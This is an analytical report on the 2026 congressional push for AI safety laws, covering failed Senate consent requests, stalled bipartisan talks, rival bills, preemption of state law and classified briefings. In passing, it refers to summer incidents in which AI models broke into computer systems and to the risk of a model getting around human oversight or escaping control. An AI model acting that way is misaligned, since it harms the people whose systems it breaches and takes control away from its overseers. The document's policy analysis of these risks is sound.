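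Even a popular bill can move slowly. In September 2025 the Senate voted 84 to 14 for cloture on taking up the annual defense bill, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Senate schedule*. Kennedy and Paul were the only Republicans among the 14. The Senate didn't pass the bill until 9 October, about five weeks later, largely because senators were arguing over which amendments would get votes.

The Senate can skip the first round of cloture if the House has sent back a Senate bill with changes, because it can take up the House's message without debating whether to do so. The leader can then offer an entirely new text as an amendment. If Thune had had a suitable message on 14 September, he could have filed a petition that afternoon, held the cloture vote on Wednesday and passed an AI bill on Thursday the 17th. The House would then have had to agree before leaving the same day. So the Senate,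 like the House, had just enough time to pass a bill that the leadership wanted and a large majority supported, but no AI bill had reached that point.

### Did the sponsors expect to succeed?

A sceptic could say that both requests were for show. Senators know that one objection can block a request, and a failed request still produces a speech, a video clip and a named opponent. The day before Kennedy's attempt, the Associated Press asked around Congress and heard from both parties that nothing would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed Congress's other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner himself said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

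The description fits Warner's request better than Kennedy's. The House had been gone for 12 days. Cruz was known to be working on a rival bill, and Warner's would have bypassed Cruz's committee. Schatz told reporters that day that the Senate should deal with AI in the lame-duck session unless there was a catastrophe before the election. Warner's seat was also on the ballot five weeks later. He may have been sincere about the policy, but he can hardly have expected Cruz to let it through.

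Kennedy's attempt looks more like a real, if careless, effort to pass a bill. He didn't face voters again until 2028, his bill was short, and he left control of the switch with the companies to make the bill easier to accept. But his uncertainty about whether anyone would object suggests that nobody had properly polled the Senate offices, which a sponsor would do first if passing the bill mattered more than making the speech. Still, a senator who thinks no larger bill can pass loses little by trying a small one without preparation.

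A bill can still pass by unanimous consent after a first request fails. A senator objected in June 2024 to Durbin's bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, but the Senate passed it by unanimous consent six weeks later. The Senate passed it again in the new Congress on 13 January 2026 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). The objection was easier to settle because the bill dealt with a harm most people already understood and didn't create a regulator. Warner would have had to settle both who regulates and what happens to state law, and Cruz objected to the core of the bill.

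Paul and Cruz both defended their objections as protection against hasty law. Paul said the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He made the same argument in December 2024, when he blocked a bill to help state and local authorities track drones and said the Senate must not "rush" to grant surveillance powers before the committees had considered them (Casiano, *Rand Paul blocks bill responding to drone sightings*). That objection delayed the change but did not prevent it, since Congress gave state and local police powers against drones a year later in the annual defense bill.

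The argument that the two AI bills were rushed is strong but limited. Neither bill had had a hearing or a markup. Kennedy wanted his passed on the day he introduced it, and passing Warner's by unanimous consent would have created a federal regulator without a recorded vote. Unanimous consent works well for bills that have already been through committee, because most objections have been raised by then. Both sponsors were using it in place of committee review.

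But an objection stops a bill without getting anyone to examine it. Paul's study committee would have needed its own legislation or leadership support. Cruz, however, could have scheduled a hearing on Warner's text at any time, since he chaired the committee that would normally handle a bill creating a board in the Commerce Department. Two days after he objected, the Senate had left Washington until after the election.

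## Agreeing on a text: committees, regulators and state law

When Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill on 29 September, he told the Senate that he was working on another with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Those talks had already stalled. The three negotiators had more control over procedure than anyone else who tried to legislate that month, but they never published a text, because they couldn't agree on one that enough senators would accept. The main disputes were over how much power a regulator should have over a company's models and whether federal law should override state law. The other AI bills of 2026 differ on the same two questions.

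### The Senate talks, 10 to 29 September

Klobuchar had promised the bill almost six weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, which LaCasse wrote had largely motivated it. At a hearing on 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*.

The resignation did make the bill look urgent. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week. Gold's sources called it the only viable option before 2027, a later deadline than the election because it leaves time for the lame-duck session. AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff their comments on the draft.

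The negotiators described the bill differently in public. Klobuchar spoke of "the risks posed by AI systems" in general, while Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". If Cruz's description was right, the bill had little to do with the summer's incidents, in which models broke into computer systems.

Reuters got the main terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026) summarized them in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*:

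- Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care, an idea from negligence law, requires a company to take reasonable care rather than run a specified list of tests. A court or regulator decides afterwards whether it did. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than statutes do, and it saves drafters a lot of argument over details. But nobody knows exactly what counts as reasonable until there has been a case, and with catastrophic risks the first case may come only after the harm has happened.

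The power to block a release partly makes up for this, because the government can use it beforehand. But someone still has to judge whether a model is unsafe, and the negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would hold. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The power to block releases would also not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which had not been released.

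Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks, though she had given feedback in the past. She raised concerns publicly on 9 September, and two days later Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, predicted a "rocky road". Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. On 15 September she told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards", Roll Call reported.

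In March, Cantwell had called herself "committed" to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). Her position in September left room for a bargain in which a federal standard replaced some state laws, but negotiators would have had to make that standard strong first.

Outside groups pushed in the same direction. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer. Their minimum terms were binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The reported Senate draft at best partly met the first demand, and it contradicted the last.

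By then Thune sounded doubtful. He told reporters on the 15th that the bill was the "right approach" but that they would have to see whether it got "any traction". Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement and any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, adding that he was "frustrated by that".

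Disagreements with Anthropic also put a bill on hold when the senators were close to proposing it, according to the market news service Newsquawk's summary of a report by the news site Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, which would let the department order a company to stop.

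This comes from anonymous sources, but it fits with a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had reportedly feared in September that the Senate bill would let the industry police itself. A company can worry about that and still not want a particular department to have the power to stop a release, but senators who wanted the support of both Anthropic and OpenAI had a hard job.

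### Why there was no markup

Cruz had already put off an AI markup once. He had been considering 29 July, according to Duball, but called off the session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, as Stan reported. In June he had said that the markup was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law" and that he would choose the bills after seeing where the parties could agree.

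Cruz could hold a markup without Democrats if all 15 Republicans on the Commerce Committee attended. A Senate committee can send a bill to the floor only when a majority of its members are physically present, and Republicans held 15 of the committee's 28 seats. Democrats had used this requirement against Cruz before, by staying away from a markup during a government shutdown. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz: Democrats Block Bipartisan Committee Initiatives* that Democrats had written or co-written every bill on that day's agenda.

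But a party-line markup would have achieved little, because the bill would still have needed at least seven Democratic votes on the floor, even if no Republican defected. The senior Democrat on a committee usually bargains with the chair on behalf of the party's other members. Klobuchar was bargaining in Cantwell's place, without authority to commit the committee's other 12 Democrats, so a deal between her and Cruz might not have won seven Democratic votes.

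The three senators' failure to agree on a text mattered more than the lack of a committee markup. If they had agreed and found 60 votes, Thune could have used Rule XIV to put their bill on the calendar without sending it to committee. Committees were also willing to deal with AI in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 bills had cleared committee, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

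In 2025, Cruz was drafting a bill to exempt AI companies from federal regulations while they tested and developed products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025). By September 2026, he was negotiating a duty of care and a power to block models. This shift helps explain why Cantwell still doubted how much of either provision would remain in the final text, and why Cruz felt he had already made the larger concession.

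### The 2026 bills compared

Other members did publish texts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most developed one, which has gone through three versions.

The first was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released on 4 June with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover models used only internally,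 including the chance that a model might get around human oversight.

The draft also relied on "independent verification organizations", private auditors that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license. CAISI is a Commerce Department office that exists today only because the department chose to create it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the trade group NetChoice feared audits would expose trade secrets, while the consumer group Public Citizen thought the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

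On 23 July, the same six members introduced the second version as the FRONTIER Act. Its duties increase with the developer's size and include outside audits, incident reports and regular assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version also closes a gap, which the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Under the June draft, a laboratory with ample investment but no sales could train a frontier model without having any duties. The July bill applies the basic duties to any developer from the day its training run passes a set amount of computation. That would plausibly cover an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach, if its training used enough computation.

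Trahan published a third version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. At the start of December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, proposed a draft SAFE AI Act at about the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three proposals. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 and were still pressing for a vote on it a year later.

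| Proposal and sponsors | Regulator | Developers' duties | Power to block a model | Effect on state law | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, undergo outside audits | None reported; fines instead | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
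| FRONTIER Act, July bill: the same six | Commerce Department | Similar, but rising with the developer's size | None in the sponsors' summary | Overrides laws on development for three years, more narrowly | Introduced 23 July; no House vote |
| FRONTIER Act, revised: Trahan (D) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Revised text, November 2026 |
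| AI Risk Evaluation Act: Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department | Take part in a federal testing program | Yes, for developers that don't take part | No override | Introduced September 2025; no Senate vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act: Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Department of Homeland Security | Build a kill switch into powerful models | Yes, by ordering a shutdown | No override reported | No House vote |
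| MONITOR Act: Schiff (D) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Undergo outside evaluation and get approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger state laws | Introduced by 4 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act: Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Host government evaluators, meet federal standards, accept liability | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

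The bills differ most on who examines the models. Trahan and Schiff rely on private auditors, which would be quicker to set up than a large federal laboratory. But an auditor that depends on a few developers for business has a reason to be lenient with them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. That avoids the conflict of interest, but the government would have to hire people who could earn far more at those same companies.

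The timing of the examination matters at least as much. Schiff's bill centers on approval before release. The SAFE AI Act covers models before a company deploys them, even internally, which fits the summer's events better. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, the step that Coxon and John Kennedy feared most. They also noted that the Act's main weakness is delay, since most of its measures, apart from emergency orders, would not take effect for 18 months.

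Hawley and Blumenthal propose a smaller first step, a testing program in the Energy Department. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it". Their bill is probably the easiest of these to explain to a reluctant Republican, but it would leave out the people in the Commerce Department who do that testing now, unless the two departments worked together.

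### Who should regulate: Washington or the states

Congress can override state law in two ways. It can set a floor, as it does with the minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. Or it can set a ceiling, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating air fares. Supporters of AI preemption mostly want a ceiling for at least part of AI regulation.

Their best argument is that one large state's rules on developing a model become national rules in practice, because a developer trains a model once and then offers it in all 50 states. If Illinois restricts how a chatbot may talk to children, the company can change the product just for users in Illinois, but a restriction on training would affect everyone in the country, including people who can't vote there. Contradictory training rules from two states might be impossible to satisfy with one model. The American Action Forum's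 *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the June draft's override aims to avoid such fragmentation and keep the governance of frontier models federal.

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. The post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes this as a trade in which the country gets federal transparency duties and the states stop regulating development.

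But the trade was uneven because, as the same post notes, the override covered the development of any AI model, while the federal duties applied only to large frontier developers. For everyone else, the draft would have removed state rules without replacing them with these federal duties. People also disagreed about what the draft would remove. A heading in the draft referred to the "federalization" of state laws, and Trahan's office included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in its list of laws the draft would "federalize".

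DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also said the language could reach all three, but the Washington Examiner wrote that the Illinois law would survive. Courts would have had to settle the question.

Opponents of preemption argue that states have passed binding rules for frontier developers and Congress has not. An override replaces existing protection with protection that depends on a new federal office, its budget and the attitude of whoever runs it. It also stops states from responding to new developments while it is in force, and even a three-year sunset, though short by the standards of most laws, is a long time in AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said that the June draft took the current floor and turned it "into a federal ceiling".

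In September, Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opponents of preemption can see this as a state stepping in while Congress does nothing, and supporters can see it as one state trying to decide what a California company may build for the whole country.

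The dispute doesn't follow party lines closely enough for the parties to settle it by simply trading votes. Cruz and many technology companies wanted to override state AI laws, but Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". After Congress twice declined to override those laws in 2025, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described an opposing coalition that included child-safety groups, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. According to Transformer, both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal standard in return.

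The obvious compromise is a strong standard with an override of state law attached, but each half loses votes. Strengthening the standard might win over Cantwell, but it loses Republicans who want the industry to take the lead. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Widening the override brings back some of those Republicans and the companies, but loses Democrats, safety groups and people like Roy. Dropping the override loses Cruz, who had objected to Warner's bill partly because it left the "patchwork" of state laws in place.

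The three versions of the Obernolte and Trahan bill show this. The June draft had the broadest override, and safety groups immediately objected, including Carson's, which a few days earlier had begun running ads in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. The July bill narrowed the override and strengthened the audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing of AI companies, praised it in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but it still put off some Democrats in September. The November revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte is not sponsoring it, although Trahan says they are still talking. Other parts of the bill also changed, so the override may not be the only reason. Still, a sponsor who gives up preemption should expect to lose some Republicans.

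None of the three latest bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That is true of what sponsors are willing to propose, but it is weaker evidence about what can pass, since only one Republican, Maloy, backs any of the three bills.

Congress could make the trade easier to accept by overriding only the state duties that a federal duty replaces, and only once the federal rules are in force. It could also let a company satisfy a state's reporting requirement with its federal report. Committees use markups to settle such details, which take longer to write than a clause that simply preempts state law or preserves it.

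### Committee territory, and whether AI needs its own committee

The choice of regulator also affects which committees consider the bill. In the Senate, the parliamentarian normally sends a bill to the one committee that covers its main subject, which for rules on AI companies is usually Commerce. In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee and can add others, each for the parts of the bill within its jurisdiction.

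Even a bill that relies only on the Commerce Department can go to two House committees. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the Science Committee oversees, while Energy and Commerce handles rules for interstate business. Lieu and Moran's shutdown power would interest the Homeland Security Committee, and the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would interest Judiciary.

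The June draft would have involved still more committees, because it also dealt with schools, labor statistics and cybersecurity. A bill that broad can attract many members, but many committee chairs can also delay it. A narrower bill has fewer committees to get through. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the frontier rules separately, as part of the wider framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

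Some Democrats wanted a new committee instead. In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the push for a select committee with subpoena power if their party won the chamber, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it, as LaCasse noted. Senators John Hickenlooper and Chris Van Hollen also called for a dedicated panel. Unlike a select committee, which belongs to one chamber, a joint committee has members from both, which could help with AI legislation because the House and Senate must pass identical text.

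The case for such a panel is reasonable. Its members would have time to learn a difficult subject, and they could examine both the company's and the regulator's handling of an incident in a single investigation, without being limited by one committee's jurisdiction. Subpoenas would also help where companies now choose what to disclose. Congress learned about the summer's breaches largely from the companies' own accounts.

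But existing committees can issue subpoenas too, and Hawley's subcommittee was already preparing an investigation of OpenAI. Many select committees can hold hearings and write reports but can't send a bill to the floor, so their recommendations go back to the standing committees whose divisions they were supposed to overcome. Members of those standing committees have a strong incentive to keep their control over legislation, and LaCasse reported that Democrats with existing oversight roles could be hard to win over.

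A select committee can speed up a bill if the leadership gives it real power. In June 2002, the House created a nine-member panel to handle the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. A dozen standing committees sent recommendations, the panel settled their differences, and the House passed the bill in late July. The process worked because the Speaker and the president both wanted the department and a proposal already existed.

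In September 2026, a select committee would have been slower than a bill. The House, where Mike Johnson controlled the floor, would first have had to pass a resolution to create it, and a joint committee would also have needed the Senate's agreement. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January and could then create a select committee in the House by a simple majority. Unless they also let it write legislation, Cantwell's committee and its House counterparts will still have to agree on the text.

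## Classified briefings: what they can and cannot change

On 14 September 2026, while Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were still negotiating their bill, Chuck Schumer asked the Trump administration to give the whole Senate a closed-door briefing on the risks of AI. A briefing doesn't advance a bill procedurally, but alarming information may make senators more willing to vote for one. This works best when senators doubt that a danger exists, but in September most of them accepted the danger and disagreed about the remedy. Schumer was also asking an administration that opposed regulation to make the case for it.

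### How a briefing comes about

No Senate rule entitles senators to an all-senators briefing, so officials come only if the administration agrees to send them. Any senator may ask for one, but the request usually comes from a party leader. The majority leader is best placed to ask because he can avoid scheduling votes during the briefing. The White House and the departments then choose the speakers and decide how much they may reveal.

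A classified briefing takes place in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room built to keep out eavesdroppers. The Senate's is under the Capitol Visitor Center, and everyone leaves their phones outside. Senators may see classified material because they hold office, without the background check other people need. Their aides need both a clearance and a reason to attend, and leaders often keep most of them out. Since aides draft the bills, a senator can leave convinced that a threshold in the text is wrong but be unable to tell the person writing it why.

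After a classified briefing, members can tell reporters how worried they are and repeat anything already public, but they can't reveal the classified content. Under the Senate's rules, a senator who does so risks expulsion and an aide risks dismissal. House members must also take an oath of secrecy before they see classified material. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. The Senate Intelligence Committee can also authorize disclosure by voting to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. Neither immunity nor a vote helps a senator who wants to quote a classified test result in debate that afternoon.

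Some briefings are for much smaller groups, and the law gives those groups stronger claims to information.

| Briefing | Who attends | What obliges the administration | Use in passing a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senators | Up to 100 senators and few aides | Nothing, unless Congress has required the briefing by law | Reaches everyone who will vote, but usually once and briefly |
| Intelligence committee | One chamber's committee and its cleared staff | The National Security Act, for intelligence activities | Members can follow up for months, but can't tell most colleagues the details |
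| Eight senior leaders | The four party leaders, and the top member of each party on both intelligence committees | The same act, when the president limits notice of a covert action | Very little, since the eight can't share what they hear |

The duty to inform the intelligence committees would clearly cover a spy agency's report on a Chinese laboratory, but it is much less clear that it covers the Commerce Department's tests of an American company's model. A briefing for the eight leaders would have helped even less in September. Five of them (Thune, Schumer, Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries and Mark Warner) had already taken public positions on AI legislation, and Thune needed votes from senators outside the group.

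### Schumer's request

Schumer wanted senior officials to answer questions on three subjects, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026):

- **Testing.** How does the administration test frontier models before companies deploy them, and how does it judge severe risks? Officials had a framework for this but had not published it.
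- **China.** What is the government doing to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and other critical technology out of China?
- **Cyberattacks.** How will it defend hospitals, water systems, power grids, schools, election systems and telephone networks against attackers who use AI?

In an earlier letter to the Department of Homeland Security, which Senate Democrats published, he asked for a plan by 1 July to coordinate the national response to hacking with frontier AI. The third subject in September overlaps with much of that request, which suggests he had not received a satisfactory answer.

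Other senators also felt uninformed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to put Anthropic under export controls for a time, as a group of senators recounted in August in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The senators objected to what they called a "black-box" process, CyberScoop reported. They wanted the executive branch to keep Congress fully informed when using powers Congress had delegated.

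There is no public sign that Schumer's briefing took place. His statement named no date or officials, and the Senate left Washington at the start of October. A classified meeting of the whole Senate is also hard to hide, because reporters wait outside and question senators as they leave. On 6 October the testing framework was still secret, and by then two Democratic senators were asking officials how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

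Schumer had little leverage because, as minority leader, he controlled neither the Senate's schedule nor any committee's subpoenas. But some Republicans shared his concerns. On 24 September, Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more AI oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). A joint request from Schumer and a few Republicans would have been harder to ignore, particularly if it had covered only cyberattacks.

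The three subjects might also have pushed senators toward different conclusions. An account of weak testing would have strengthened the case for a federal regulator. But a session on China would probably have reinforced many Republicans' fear of slowing American companies down, and Johnson was already arguing against a moratorium on those grounds. Schumer could choose the questions, but the administration would have decided how much of the hour to spend on each.

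### Sanders's briefing and the House caucus

Bernie Sanders arranged a private session that didn't need the administration's help. He invited senators of both parties to meet three experts from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 September (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The experts were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

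Three days after the session went ahead, Cirrone (2026) reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* that Tegmark thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He wanted an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines before companies may sell them. That is a different remedy from the pause in Sanders's own bill.

Because none of the material was classified, senators could repeat what they heard to their aides, to reporters and on the Senate floor. They also heard from someone who had studied the main incident and worked for neither the company nor the government. But a briefing by the Senate's best-known supporter of a pause probably drew mostly senators who were already worried.

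The briefing had no visible effect on votes. Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's kill switch bill the same evening, and two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold reported. One hour with three experts was unlikely to settle either dispute, so this outcome is weak evidence against briefings in general.

After a serious AI security incident, the House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to quickly gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers and help work out a response, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus started on 19 November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer.

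If the caucus has experts ready, it could question a company within days, so members wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account. But a caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so a company with something embarrassing to explain can decline to come. It also can't send a bill to the floor. Its seven Republicans may matter more than its briefings, because senators are easier to persuade when a House bill has support from both parties.

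### The first classified AI briefing, July 2023

The Senate had already tried a classified briefing on AI under much better conditions. In June 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, joined Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich in announcing three sessions for senators. Axios' *Senators to hold AI briefings* (2023) lists their topics as the current state of AI, how the United States could stay ahead, and, for the classified session, how the US military and US adversaries were using the technology.

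That session took place on 11 July in a SCIF at the Capitol, according to GovConWire's *White House, DOD, IC Officials to Brief Senators on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). All 100 senators were invited. *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (Elkind, 2023) listed the speakers, including Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary. About 70 senators came, and the next day Schumer called the briefing a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

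Senators left their first classified briefing on AI more worried about the risks but without a clear plan for legislation, The Hill reported in *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Schumer said comprehensive legislation would take "not years, and not days and weeks, but months", according to Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023).

More meetings followed, including nine closed forums that autumn, and in May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap for the committees. The Senate AI Working Group's *AI Roadmap* says the briefings revealed "broad bipartisan interest in AI" and the need for more discussion. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, Schumer then gathered the committee chairs and urged them to approve bills. The Congress ended in January 2025, almost 18 months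 after the classified session, without passing a law on frontier models.

This result counts against the idea that a secret briefing leads to legislation, since Schumer had a friendly administration, Republican partners and plenty of time. But the session was mainly about defense and foreign rivals, and nobody designed it to persuade senators that an American company's model might escape control. The third session, two weeks later, again emphasized opportunity. Richard Blumenthal said afterwards that the speakers had discussed AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and the need to invest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023). The roadmap then emphasized new funding, which is roughly what one would expect after those sessions.

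Some critics think the secrecy did harm. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that without public hearings, neither voters nor the press understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Both work for a group that campaigns for AI rules, and they wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings. They are right that a closed session creates no public pressure on a reluctant senator. But senators held public hearings on AI in 2023, including a widely watched one in May with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and those didn't produce a law either.

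### The attack on New York that didn't happen

The best test of whether a briefing can win votes came in 2012. On the evening of 7 March, the Obama administration showed senators of both parties a simulated cyberattack on New York City's power supply during a summer heat wave. The officials present included Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano and FBI Director Robert Mueller.

The administration wanted votes for the Cybersecurity Act, a bill by independent Joe Lieberman and Republican Susan Collins. It would have set security standards for companies that ran power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The bill had three advantages that Schumer lacked in September 2026: the president supported it, a Democrat set the Senate's schedule, and the simulation showed exactly the danger it addressed.

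The sponsors also made concessions. In July they replaced mandatory standards with voluntary ones and offered legal protections to companies that adopted them. The cloture vote on 2 August still failed, 52 to 46, eight votes short of the 60 needed, with five Republicans in favor. A second cloture vote failed 51 to 47 on 14 November, in the lame-duck session.

Many of the opponents accepted that the threat was serious. John McCain and several other Republicans had introduced their own cybersecurity bill on 1 March, six days before the simulation. It would have encouraged companies and the government to share information about threats, without setting standards. McCain's side and the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, feared that voluntary standards would become regulation. They also complained that the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, had skipped a committee markup. The parties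 fought over which amendments would get a vote.

The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee backed competing bills, even though both could see far more intelligence about foreign hackers than almost any other senator. Dianne Feinstein, the chair, co-sponsored the Lieberman bill, while Saxby Chambliss, the vice chair, backed McCain's.

Nobody knows how many votes the simulation won, because nobody took a reliable count beforehand. Some of the five Republicans may have been in the room and changed their minds. Still, the administration put on the most dramatic briefing it could, and its bill fell well short of the votes it needed even after the sponsors weakened it.

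In 2022, Congress finally required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The year before, hackers had forced the shutdown of a major fuel pipeline, and drivers in several states had queued for gas. There had been many other hacks over the preceding decade, so the pipeline attack can't fully explain the law. But voters had seen the gas lines, and senators could talk about them freely. In 2026, the Hugging Face breach was already public too, though it had not left anyone without fuel or power.

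### Why secret evidence rarely settles a vote

A classified briefing can change a senator's vote only if the government has information the senator lacks and is willing to share it. The information also has to bear on the senator's actual reason for opposing the bill. The senator then has to defend the new position to voters who can't see the evidence.

In September 2026 the second condition was the hardest to meet, because Cruz, Paul and Maria Cantwell objected mainly to the terms of the bills. No test result can show whether Congress should override California's law. A frightening result could have hardened everyone's position, since Cantwell could have cited it to argue for stronger rules and Cruz for a single national standard.

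The government also may not have known much more than senators did. The companies had already published accounts of the summer's incidents, and most of what remained unknown was probably in the companies' own logs. Officials may well have had unpublished test results and useful intelligence about China, but these would have added to the case for action and not helped senators choose which bill to pass.

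Senators hardly needed secret evidence to explain a vote for a safety bill, because many voters were already worried about AI. In June, 52 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, a figure that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. Secrecy would have been a bigger problem for supporters trying to persuade colleagues. If an opponent calls the risk speculative, a senator who has seen the evidence can only reply that the risk is worse than people think. The opponent may also have attended the same briefing and drawn a different conclusion.

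### What officials leave out

Senators got a new example of the administration's control on 17 September, three days after Schumer's request. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave the Armed Services Committee a classified briefing on how he was carrying out the national defense strategy, two days after the deadline set by the annual defense law. He arrived without an opening statement and gave little of the update that senators expected, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* (2026), an Associated Press story.

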